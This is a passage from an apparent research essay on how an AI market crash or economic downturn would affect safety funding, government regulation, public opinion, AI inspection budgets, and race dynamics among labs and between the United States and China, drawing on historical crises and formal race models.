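Todd also worried about the field's reputation. People who had warned about powerful AI could look like alarmists who had fallen for a bubble, and legislators would feel less urgency for some years. Lost grants and hostile articles would hurt morale, leading to quarrels and more bad press. Todd considered this reaction partly irrational, since a 50% fall in AI shares might add only a couple of years to Todd's forecast for transformative AI.

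*We're not prepared for an AI market crash* predicts nearly the reverse. It expects journalists to turn against the labs, executives to be distracted and short of money, and campaigners to have their best chance to restrict AI. Who is right probably depends on what causes the crash. If customers stopped paying, Todd's fear seems more likely to come true. If shares fell after a serious AI accident, or because voters wanted restrictions, as happened in November 2026, people who had issued warnings would look sensible.

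Some donors deliberately hold AI shares, a strategy they call mission hedging. They will have more money if AI advances quickly and the danger grows, and less if AI disappoints and they need less. This works only if the danger falls along with the share price. But as Todd later pointed out, compute would keep growing for a while after a cut in spending. Donors would therefore lose their money well before that growth slowed. TNW argues that a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for auditing AI just as the case for auditing grew stronger.

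### Reserves, other investments and lower prices

A research group that has a year's spending in savings and loses 70% of its income can cover the gap for about 17 months (12 ÷ 0.7), the length of the average American recession since 1855. Covering the same loss for as long as technology shares fell after 2000 would take 21 months' spending in savings. Money held in savings can't pay for research now, so a group that expects dangerous AI within three years may reasonably keep less.

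Donors can also spend more of what they have left. Mintz and Hagle, writing for the MacArthur Foundation, report that the foundation and some others have recently raised their payouts because of deep cuts in federal spending. Raising payouts is easier for a donor with varied investments. Suppose a foundation has $10 billion and gives away $500 million a year. If it owns only AI shares and they fall by 70%, it must pay out 16.7% of its remaining $3 billion each year to keep up its grants, and without new returns it would run out of money in six years. If half of its money is in bonds that hold their value, it has $6.5 billion left and needs to pay out only 7.7%.

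Donors who sell their AI shares would miss most of the gains if AI succeeds. Todd estimates that AI companies could then grow from about 5% of the stock market to more than half. One commenter replied that holding the shares also gives donors a reason to oppose limits on AI companies. Another suggested buying investments that rise when AI shares fall, so that donors have money if a crash gives alignment researchers more time. That seems sensible for at least one large donor, since most of the others are betting that AI shares will rise.

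Lower prices would let the remaining money buy more. Suppose a research group spends 70% of its budget on staff and 30% on compute. If a bust cuts salaries by 10% and chip rents by half, the same work costs 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78% of what it did, so the group could lose 22% of its income without doing less. If it lost 70%, it could do only about 38% of its former work. Hiring might also become easier, because labs pay their employees partly in shares, so a crash narrows the gap between a lab's offer and a charity's.

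Only a group that still has cash can take advantage of this, and only in some contractions. If degraded supply chains doubled chip rents but salaries didn't change, the same work would cost 30% more, and a group with a steady budget would do 23% less of it.

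## What governments would do in a downturn

If companies and donors cut their spending on safety, more of the work would fall to governments. A crash could lead to strict rules, because AI companies would have lost money, allies and credibility. Governments short of growth and tax revenue could instead protect any industry that was still expanding. The United States did some of each after 2008, when Congress tightened the rules for banks in 2010 and loosened the rules for young companies less than two years later.

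### The case for acting after a crash

In *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, Remmelt Ellen would rather campaign for restrictions after a market crash than after an AI accident. An accident bad enough to change people's minds would mean models could already do great harm, and the industry might still raise money to build supposedly safer ones.

Ellen thinks AI safety researchers are badly placed to take advantage of a crash. Many of them advise labs and governments from the inside, on the assumption that AI will soon be very powerful. Like Todd, Ellen expects a crash to discredit that assumption. A campaign would need artists, privacy advocates, religious groups and families harmed by deepfakes, and few people in AI safety know how to hold such a coalition together.

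Commenters on the essay doubted that the labs would be so weak. They expected the technology giants to survive and buy any lab that failed, while the public kept using AI. One pointed out that a lab can cut its research spending quickly, and Ellen agreed that it could then sell its existing models on cheap compute until investors returned. OpenAI and Anthropic were also losing more than $5 billion a year when the essay was written, whereas Anthropic now has $131 billion on hand and could spend heavily on lobbying.

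*After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026), a report from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, gives Congress a detailed list of laws to prepare. Ramzanali argues that legislators always write laws in a hurry after a crisis and shelve any reform that takes time to work out, so they should start debating now. Several proposals, such as banning circular deals and requiring companies to disclose fully how they finance data centres, deal with the likely causes of a crash, while others would change the industry permanently.

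One is a public cloud, for which the federal research centres that already run government supercomputers would buy some of the sites of bankrupt data-centre companies and rent computing time to researchers. A new one-gigawatt site costs $50 billion to $60 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for the AI Bubble*. At 20 cents on the dollar, the price in the earlier bankruptcy example, the government would pay $10 billion to $12 billion, then almost $0.9 billion a year for electricity. A year's electricity would cost about 90 times what Congress gave the American AI institute for 2024. Safety researchers could benefit a great deal, but Ramzanali proposes the cloud for public research in general, so Congress would have to reserve time for them.

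Ramzanali also wants a "Glass-Steagall for AI", named after the 1933 law that separated ordinary banks from investment banks. Companies that develop AI models could no longer own data centres or design chips. Alphabet would probably have to sell Google Cloud, and Nvidia would have to sell its stakes in the labs. Labs would then have to raise money from investors who had no chips to sell them, which might restrain spending in the next boom.

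The plan's new regulator would handle privacy, competition and transparency in digital markets. Its listed tasks don't include catastrophic risk. The proposal closest to AI safety is a short item requiring cloud companies to check who their customers are, which would help officials find out who is renting enough compute to train a dangerous model.

### What Congress did after 2001 and 2008

A crash can lead governments to write new rules, as two American laws show. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act followed accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecommunications company WorldCom. The Dodd-Frank Act, which followed the 2008 banking crisis, established about 400 new regulations and four agencies, according to Ballotpedia's *115th Congress on financial policy, 2017-2018*.

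| | Sarbanes-Oxley | Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Became law | 30 July 2002 | 21 July 2010 |
| Time since the trigger | 8 months after Enron's bankruptcy, 5 weeks after WorldCom disclosed its fraud | 22 months after the bank Lehman Brothers failed |
| Main purpose | Honest company accounts | Safer banks and protection for borrowers |
| Later loosened | Checks on smaller companies' internal controls, from 2006 | Supervision of mid-sized banks, in 2018 |

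*The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) calls this pattern the "Regulatory Sine Curve". Banks are few, rich and well organised, which gives them an advantage over the many scattered people whom bank rules protect. Public anger briefly reverses that advantage, but once the anger fades, banks can lobby quietly against one provision at a time. For example, Dodd-Frank required regulators to restrain bonuses that encourage reckless risks, but they never adopted the rules.

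Congress also raised the asset threshold above which a bank automatically faces the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Coffee points out that Countrywide, the mortgage lender at the centre of the 2008 crisis, fell between those two figures. So did Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets when it failed in 2023.

*After Dodd-Frank*, a study of how regulators implemented the law, finds that small advocacy groups with enough expertise influenced the rules, as well as businesses. AI safety already has such groups, though many depend on donors who would lose money in a downturn.

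Preparing a policy before a crisis can matter a great deal. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, proposed a consumer finance agency in 2007, before the financial crisis, and Congress created it in Dodd-Frank. Keeping it effective has been harder. The agency lost almost 40% of its staff between January 2025 and July 2026, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO. It has opened one enforcement case since adopting new priorities, compared with 8 to 56 a year in the past. Congress had funded the agency through the Federal Reserve, outside the annual budget, but this didn't protect it from a hostile administration.

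Neither law went far beyond the problem that had angered people. After an AI investment bust, Congress would probably regulate loans and accounting, and would pass rules on dangerous models only if someone had already drafted them and found a reason to attach them to the bill. Even then, a limit on very large training runs would have little effect while labs couldn't afford such runs. It would start to matter years later, when funding returned and labs could again pay lobbyists to oppose it.

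### Why governments might protect AI instead

The IMF credited AI investment with offsetting the energy shock of 2026. This gave governments a reason not to restrict the industry, because a restriction that would normally only slow growth could cause a recession when the economy is already weak.

If a country has an output of 100 and AI investment adds 1 each year, a pause that froze AI investment at its present level would always lower growth by one percentage point.

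| | Ordinary year | Energy-shock year |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the rest of the economy | +1 | −0.5 |
| Growth with rising AI investment | 2% | 0.5% |
| Growth with AI investment frozen | 1% | −0.5% |

In the example's energy-shock year, voters would blame the pause for the recession. But the example exaggerates the economic cost of a pause for a country that imports its chips. Ramzanali reports that AI-related investment accounted for more than 90% of American growth in the first half of 2025, but some of that money went to foreign factories. The example's estimate would be more realistic for South Korea or Taiwan, which make the equipment.

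Local governments have their own reasons to protect AI companies. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has more data centres than almost anywhere else in the world, has recently drawn more than a third of its general revenue from them. About forty states subsidise data centres. In Missouri, a project can avoid state and local sales taxes by investing $25 million and creating ten jobs.

Slow growth has already weakened support for AI rules in Europe. In a 2024 report, Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, blamed heavy regulation for part of Europe's lag in technology. In February 2025, the European Commission dropped a proposed law on liability for harm from AI. Coffee argues that laws already in force are harder to undo in Europe than in the United States, because no single party or leader can control the EU.

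*The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Coffee, 2012) found that the usual allies of financial reform in the United States may abandon it when jobs are at stake. Pension funds and unions normally represent investors, but they may side with banks if safer lending would mean less lending. The JOBS Act, which relaxed the rules for young companies, passed in 2012, when unemployment was still above 8%.

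Which prediction comes true probably depends on whether AI is still growing. In an AI investment bust, governments would have less to protect and more angry investors to satisfy. In a recession or an energy shortage that spared AI, they would probably defend the industry. If a bust caused a recession, they might rescue companies first and regulate them later, as they did with the banks.

### What voters care about in a recession

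AI risk resembles climate change in that the benefits of restraint are uncertain and delayed, so research on attitudes to the environment is a rough guide to public opinion on AI risk. For decades Gallup has asked Americans whether protecting the environment or economic growth should come first. More chose growth for the first time in March 2009, by 51% to 42%. Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen (2011) found that when unemployment rose in an American state, people there searched Google less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment".

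Matto Mildenberger and Anthony Leiserowitz (2017) tested this by interviewing the same Americans in 2008 and 2011, which is a stronger design because it tracks changes in individuals. Belief in climate change had fallen, but no more among people who had lost income or whose local economy had suffered. They thought changing messages from politicians explained the decline better. If they are right, concern about AI would survive a recession as long as political leaders kept talking about the issue.

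Benjamin Friedman, an economist at Harvard, argues more broadly in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005) that rising incomes make people more tolerant and generous. In his account, people judge their lives against their own past and against their neighbours. When incomes rise, most people are doing better than they used to, so they worry less about who is ahead of them. When incomes stagnate, they can get ahead only by overtaking someone else. Friedman admits that the Great Depression was an exception, since Americans responded to it with the social programmes of the New Deal.

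Later research supports parts of this. Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch (2016) studied elections in 20 rich countries from 1870 to 2014. After financial crises, far-right parties' share of the vote rose by about 30% on average and governments' majorities shrank. Ordinary recessions had no such effect. Sahil Chinoy and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 20,000 Americans on zero-sum thinking, the belief that one group can gain only if another loses. It was less common among people whose families had moved up economically and, in international data, among people who had grown up in years of fast economic growth.

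Zero-sum thinking would not necessarily help AI companies. In the survey, people who thought this way were more likely to support redistributing wealth as well as restricting immigration. These voters might favor taxing a lab that replaces workers but distrust a treaty that seems to help a foreign rival.

### The votes against data centres

Americans voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres on 3 November 2026, by a CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), and only one town sided with the industry. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that all ten Ohio towns and villages where one campaign group sought restrictions adopted them, several with about 70% of the vote. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine want to pause construction. A political fund backed by AI investors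 spent millions on the elections with little effect.

*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes these voters' anger over utility costs and pollution. Opponents also worried about water. *Polls reveal local utility hikes and noise drive US data center protests* (Tom's Hardware) reports that people's party and beliefs about AI made little difference to their views on data centres, which helps to explain why the opposition is so broad. In a Gallup poll, seven in ten Americans opposed having an AI data centre nearby (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*).

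A coalition of people worried about their bills can restrain AI even if they don't agree about its dangers. Campaigners in Ohio have proposed a statewide ban on data centres that need 25 megawatts or more, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state laws. At 1,500 watts per chip, a 25-megawatt site would hold about 17,000 chips, far too few for a frontier training run. The ban would therefore stop every new site in the state that could train a frontier model by itself.

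But a company could meet most of these complaints by generating its own clean power and cooling its chips without fresh water, and the models it trained would be just as dangerous. It could also build in another state or abroad. The votes don't require safety tests or restrict existing chips.

Energy scarcity would strengthen this opposition by raising bills. A recession might weaken it, since a town with high unemployment needs construction jobs and tax revenue more. In a bust, companies would cancel many projects themselves, and people would argue instead about who pays for the unused power lines. The backlash has also led President Trump to defend the industry, according to Levy (2026) in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*.

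### Whether inspectors would keep their jobs

The offices that would enforce AI rules are small. Britain's AI Security Institute says it has about £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. The European Commission planned for about 140 people when it set up its AI Office in 2024, and many of them work on promoting AI or on other parts of the law. In June 2025 the Trump administration removed "safety" from the American institute's name and told it to focus on standards and national security, although the economy was growing.

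Governments have cut inspectors after recessions. In 2010 Britain told its workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, to prepare for a 35% cut in state funding over four years. Ministers then reduced its unprompted inspections by about a third. From 2012, when a company broke the rules, the regulator charged it for inspectors' time. This brought in money but gave the regulator less reason to visit careful companies.

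Inspecting AI would cost little compared with what companies invest in it. If 200 sites held most of the world's large clusters, and each site needed five inspectors at $300,000 per inspector a year, including equipment and support, inspections would cost $300 million a year. That is 0.03% of the nearly $1 trillion that companies are investing in AI each year, or 0.1% if investment fell by 70%. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, spends roughly €160 million of its regular budget on this work across more than 1,300 facilities, or about €120,000 per facility.

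A government could protect inspection from a downturn by saving for it in advance. A levy of 0.1% on this year's investment would raise about $1 billion, enough to fund inspection for more than three years. But a finance ministry might freeze all recruitment in a downturn, just when labs are competing less for the same experts.

### Bans, pauses and treaties

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities and systems that show warning signs listed in the bill. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

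In a bust, a pause would sacrifice less growth because companies would already be spending less. But it could push a weak lab into bankruptcy. A lab with long contracts has to pay for its chips even if the law stops it from training new models on them, and its lenders may include pension funds and insurers. Congress would then have to choose between relaxing the pause and compensating the lab. The narrower ban would avoid some of these problems, since labs could keep selling today's models and data centres could keep running. But it would need inspectors inside the labs, because nobody can see from outside what a lab is running on its chips.

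In an energy shortage, pausing AI training would free electricity for homes and factories, so even people who don't believe in AI risk might support a pause. They would probably stop supporting it once power became cheap again.

Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of the largest economies, to seek a Manchester Compact on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the principles of human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use of AI. Most of these would cost governments little, so countries could still sign in a downturn. Independent checks would be expensive, and a government that is cutting hospital spending may not want to pay for inspections abroad. An international inspectorate would also depend on its largest members for money, as the International Atomic Energy Agency depends on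 the United States for about a quarter of its regular budget.

The G20 countries have a mixed record of keeping the agreements they made after the 2008 financial crisis. In November 2008 their leaders promised not to raise new trade barriers, but within months World Bank researchers found that 17 of the 20 members had raised them. Basel III, an agreement to make banks hold more capital, fared better. Regulators settled its main terms in 2010, though several large economies were still delaying the last parts in 2025. Basel III succeeded as far as it did because bank failures had just hurt the countries that signed it. An AI investment bust would hurt them too, but it would give them evidence about the risks of debt, while an agreement on dangerous models would need evidence about the dangers of the models themselves.

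### When there are few profits to share

Some plans would spread the gains from AI by taking part of the labs' profits. In the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, a company promises in advance to give away a share of any extraordinary profit. In their example, the company would give away 1% of its profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that.

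If world output is $100 trillion, a lab that earns $50 billion gives nothing. One that earns $500 billion gives 1% of $400 billion, or $4 billion, and one that earns $2 trillion gives $209 billion. A struggling lab owes nothing, so a bust gives it no reason to withdraw from the promise. But people who lose their jobs to AI can't rely on the money, because competition could keep profits low while AI replaced workers. Customers would then get most of the benefit as lower prices, and a government would have to help those workers with ordinary tax revenue, which also falls in a recession.

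OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested another method in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). Large companies would give 2.5% of their market value each year, in shares, to a fund owned by all citizens. A lab worth $1 trillion would contribute $25 billion even in a year without profits. If its value fell by 70%, it would contribute $7.5 billion.

A government can also buy shares when they are cheap. Ramzanali opposes bailing out AI companies, but says any relief should bring the public something in return, such as a stake in the company. The American government rescued the insurer AIG in 2008, later sold its shares, and made about $23 billion overall. A stake in a lab could raise a lot of money if AI later prospered, but it would also give the government a financial reason to oppose strict safety rules, which could lower the value of its stake.

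## How contraction would change the race to build AI

A lab or government that wants to slow down for safety has to consider what its rivals will do. Race dynamics are the pressure on rival labs or states to cut precautions to avoid falling behind. A contraction that eased this pressure could make AI safer even while safety budgets fell, but if it added to the pressure, slowing down might do little for safety.

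### A model of the race

The best-known model of this race is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and only the winner's AI matters. Each team gets a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

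Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e measures hostility. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how skilled any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where e is the hostility between teams, so the expected gain is s × e × ε/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(e × n). With five teams, e = 0.8 and μ = 2, each team chooses s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%.

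Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas to some possible effects of a contraction.

| Chance of disaster | Teams know nobody's skill | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five teams, hostility 0.8, μ = 2 | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Three teams instead of five | 17% | 42% | 46% |
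| Hostility 1 instead of 0.8 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1 instead of 2 | 75% | 80% | 79% |
| Two teams, hostility 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

If a bust bankrupted two of five labs and changed nothing else, the risk would fall in every column. But a contraction could also change μ, which measures how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. If rich labs bought the chips of failed ones, the gaps between labs would widen, and a weaker lab could gain less by skipping tests. A chip shortage that held every lab at the same level would narrow the gaps and make skipping tests more tempting. The last row could describe governments merging their struggling labs into two hostile national projects of similar skill, which would leave fewer racers but a risk no lower than at the start.

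Having fewer teams can even increase the risk. When hostility is 0.5, μ = 5 and each team knows only its own skill, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only teams with little skill take risks in this case, and they are less likely to win when there are more competitors.

The model also implies that ignorance makes the race safer. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly finds that a moratorium is stable in more cases when states are less sure who is ahead. But in both models the competitors choose only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. It finds that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Real labs can respond to each other, so the secrecy that comes with military work would probably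 make the race more dangerous.

### Why the race might slow down

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and the firms risk a disaster whenever the leader gets ahead of it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, so even selfish firms may choose to keep pace with safety knowledge.

In the simplest version, the yearly chance of disaster is the same no matter how far the firms are ahead of safety. Both firms then do better by keeping pace with safety progress than by racing if that chance is above (1 − g) × p, where g is the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed and p is how fast their profits grow when both race. If p is 10% a year and g is one half, the threshold is a 5% chance of disaster each year.

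Suppose a recession leaves customers unwilling to pay much for better models, so that racing raises profits by only 4% a year. The dividing line falls to 2%, and the firms have reason to slow down at much lower levels of danger. If layoffs also halve the speed of safety progress, the line rises to 3%. In this example, the smaller gain from racing affects the line more than the slower safety progress does.

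However, Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms are more likely to race when they put less weight on future profits. An investment bust could lower that weight, because investors would demand higher returns and a lab that might close next year has little reason to protect its profits ten years from now.

*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft bachelor's thesis that adds economic growth to the Armstrong model, implies that smaller prizes may not calm a race between countries. Richer people have more to lose and gain less from extra income, so they risk less to win. In one example, each unit of AI use adds 10% to growth, and humanity has a 25% chance of surviving the race, compared with 67% under a planner who cares about everyone. If each unit added 8% instead, Currie's formula would give a 17% chance of survival. Halving the income of the team that is behind in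 the original example lowers the chance from 25% to 23%. These results assume that the loser shares in the winner's growth, and Currie doubts that the promise of shared growth would persuade China to stop racing.

Some historical evidence supports the hopeful view. In 1922, with the world emerging from a sharp recession and governments deep in war debt, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships. The Soviet Union's economic troubles were one reason Mikhail Gorbachev sought arms control in the 1980s. But during the next slump after the naval agreement, Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

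An AI agreement would also be harder to check than one on battleships, which are easy to count. Training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", according to a June 2026 Anthropic statement quoted in Quartz (2026). A slower race would give negotiators more time to solve this problem. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes rivals more likely to race. If so, a visible slowdown in one country could help persuade another to slow down too, unless the other sees a chance to overtake.

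### When a failing lab gambles

A company close to bankruptcy may take risks that a healthy one would refuse. Suppose a firm owes 100 and has assets of 80. Under a safe plan, its lenders get the 80 and its owners get nothing. A risky plan has a one-in-five chance of turning the assets into 200 and otherwise loses everything. The risky plan is worth only 40 on average, but the owners' share averages 20, because they keep 100 after paying the debt if it succeeds.

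| Expected value | Safe plan | Risky plan |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | 0 | 20 |
| Lenders | 80 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 40 |

The owners gain 20, at a cost of 60 to the lenders. If the firm had assets of 150, the owners would refuse the same plan, because they would be trading a certain 50 for an expected 20.

American savings and loan associations, which mainly lent money for houses, are the classic example. High interest rates left many of them insolvent in the early 1980s. Regulators let them stay open, Congress let them make more kinds of investments, and many then expanded quickly into risky property. Timothy Curry and Lynn Shibut (2000) put the final cost of the crisis at about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid $124 billion. Benjamin Esty (1997) found that associations owned by shareholders took more risk than those owned by their customers. This fits the theory, since shareholders keep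 the winnings from a successful gamble.

Later research suggests that most troubled companies don't gamble. Itzhak Ben-David, Ajay Palvia and René Stulz (2019) studied distressed American banks in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014, and found that they typically slowed their lending, cut dividends and raised new capital. Erik Gilje (2016) found that oil and gas companies did less exploratory drilling, their riskiest investment, as they approached distress. Gambling is less likely when managers want to keep their jobs, as they usually do, and when lenders can impose conditions. The savings and loan associations had unusual freedom because the government insured their deposits, so savers had little reason to withdraw their money.

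AI labs have no such insurance, they rely more on shares than on loans, and investors could refuse to fund a reckless plan. But even a lab without loans can face the same choice. If it has six months of cash left and a new model needs eight months of safety tests, finishing the tests means closing before the model can earn anything. Long contracts for compute also work much like debts. And while a bank's failed gamble mostly costs other people money, a dangerous model could hurt people who never dealt with the lab. Owners and lenders can ignore that harm unless the law makes them pay for it.

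A lab that falls behind may also take more risks. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had several hundred participants play a race game in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half, but each unsafe choice increased the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. Participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind and when their opponent had just chosen it.

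The evidence about opponents is stronger than the evidence about race position, which had a barely significant effect in one version of the analysis and no significant effect in another. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their original hypotheses had failed. If people in labs behave similarly, one desperate lab could lead its healthier rivals to cut corners too.

A well-funded lab can more easily afford to delay a model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that on 30 November Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It is also moving more than 100 people from the teams that build its models to safety and security work. At the summer's rate, six weeks of computing costs about $4.6 billion, or 3.5% of the $131 billion Anthropic has on hand. A lab with $5 billion would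 spend nearly all of it on the same bill.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement of the delay, but this is poor evidence that investors reward caution, because rumours had spread over the weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Several labs' safety policies take their rivals into account. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause if it couldn't keep risks at an acceptable level, Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company dropped the commitment in February 2026. According to Semafor, one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

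Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. An appendix describes three cases in which competitors affect Anthropic's commitments.

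- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risks. This ends if it no longer believes it has a "significant lead".
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.
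- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

Under the policy, Anthropic would also "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, sees the change as a question of trust, because the company abandoned a promise not to proceed if that would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the revision, thinks the earlier strategy of specific commitments was a mistake.

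OpenAI's framework has a similar clause, which says OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another lab releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it will keep its safeguards more protective than the other lab's.

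None of these clauses lets a lab relax its precautions because it is short of money, but a rival's money troubles could trigger them. Suppose Anthropic has four competitors with highly capable models, and each has a 90% chance of keeping strong safeguards, independently of the others. The probability that all four do so is 0.9⁴, or 66%. If financial pressure lowers each chance to 70%, the probability falls to 24%, and Anthropic's commitment to match them would probably not apply. If the same downturn left only two competitors, each still at 70%, the probability that both keep strong safeguards would be 49%. A bust would therefore damage these promises least if the weakest labs closed instead of struggling on.

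Financial pressure could also affect how a lab judges its position in the race. A lab that has cut its research budget may sincerely conclude that it has lost its lead, and outsiders can't easily check whether it is right.

A contraction could even make it harder to tell when Anthropic's commitments should begin. The policy counts a model as highly capable if it can replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Suppose a researcher costs $1 million a year and an AI replacement costs $4 million. The model would qualify, but if a chip shortage doubled the AI's cost to $8 million, the same model would no longer qualify on this test.

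The other test is whether AI has helped to double the pace of progress. In the policy's example, compute and algorithms normally each improve threefold in a year, a combined 9-fold gain, so doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain in a year. If compute still triples, algorithms must improve 27-fold. If compute grows only 1.4-fold, as it might under flat spending, they must improve 58-fold. The July revision clarifies that the test is not met if AI only keeps progress steady while other factors slow it down, because Anthropic thinks the trend may then just continue. But when funding returned, the lab would have both the new money and the automated researchers.

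Laws that bind every lab would reduce the need for competitor clauses. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes legislation that includes a limit on how fast AI systems can build their own successors. Nolan reports that labs might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. A struggling lab would find a long wait expensive, but it could use its chips to serve customers in the meantime, and it would know that its rivals had to wait too.

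### The United States and China

Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls, and rejects a complete pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Anything that narrows that lead could weaken this argument for caution.

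Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) predicts that a bust would help China. American labs would lay off skilled staff and raise their prices. Chinese developers would suffer less because they draw on state money as well as private capital, and many focus on cheap, open models. They could win customers in poorer countries, who would find it expensive to switch back later.

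Progress in 2026 has contradicted one part of this argument, Chatham House's view that language models were reaching a plateau. But the financial comparison doesn't depend on a plateau, since investors can lose money on a technology that keeps improving.

China would start far behind in compute. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, one of the largest in China, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares only two sites, but the reasons for the gap apply across China. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its chips use more energy for the same work.

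A large lead in compute can disappear if the leader's growth slows. Suppose American companies have seven times as much compute as Chinese ones. If American compute grows only 1.4-fold a year after a bust, while the Chinese state pays to double China's each year, the ratio falls to 2.4 after three years and reaches 1 after about five and a half. American officials who foresaw this could decide that they had to build powerful AI before they lost their lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the fear of lagging behind a rival could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

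A doubling every year would be difficult for China, however. Even with more money, it can't quickly replace the chipmaking machines that export controls keep out. China also has economic troubles, including a property slump that began in 2021, heavily indebted local governments and a shrinking population. It exported over $1 trillion more in goods than it imported in 2025, so a world recession would hit its factories hard. Only part of its AI funding comes from the state. DeepSeek, one of its best-known labs, grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba and Tencent buy chips with their commercial profits.

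Which country would lose more therefore depends on the kind of contraction. An AI investment bust would probably hurt the United States more, because much more American money is at stake. Losing Taiwan's factories would also hurt American companies more than Chinese ones, which already manage with fewer advanced chips. Expensive oil would be worse for China, which imports most of its supply, although its data centres can run on domestic coal and renewable power. A general recession would not obviously favour either country.

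Chatham House also expects labs in a bust to pursue military contracts, since governments would be among the few reliable customers left. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The full $200 million would pay for less than two days of Anthropic's computing at the rate it reached in summer 2026. Military contracts of roughly this size couldn't keep today's labs going, but they could support a much smaller lab or pay for a few projects that no commercial investor would fund.

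Military work would increase hostility and secrecy. A Chinese official who learned that a struggling American lab now worked mainly for the Pentagon would have reason to fear what it was building, and inspectors would find it harder to get access to the lab. Chatham House also expects AI governance to diverge, with Western countries concentrating on military uses and security while China spreads civilian AI at home and abroad.

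### Whether economic decline leads to war

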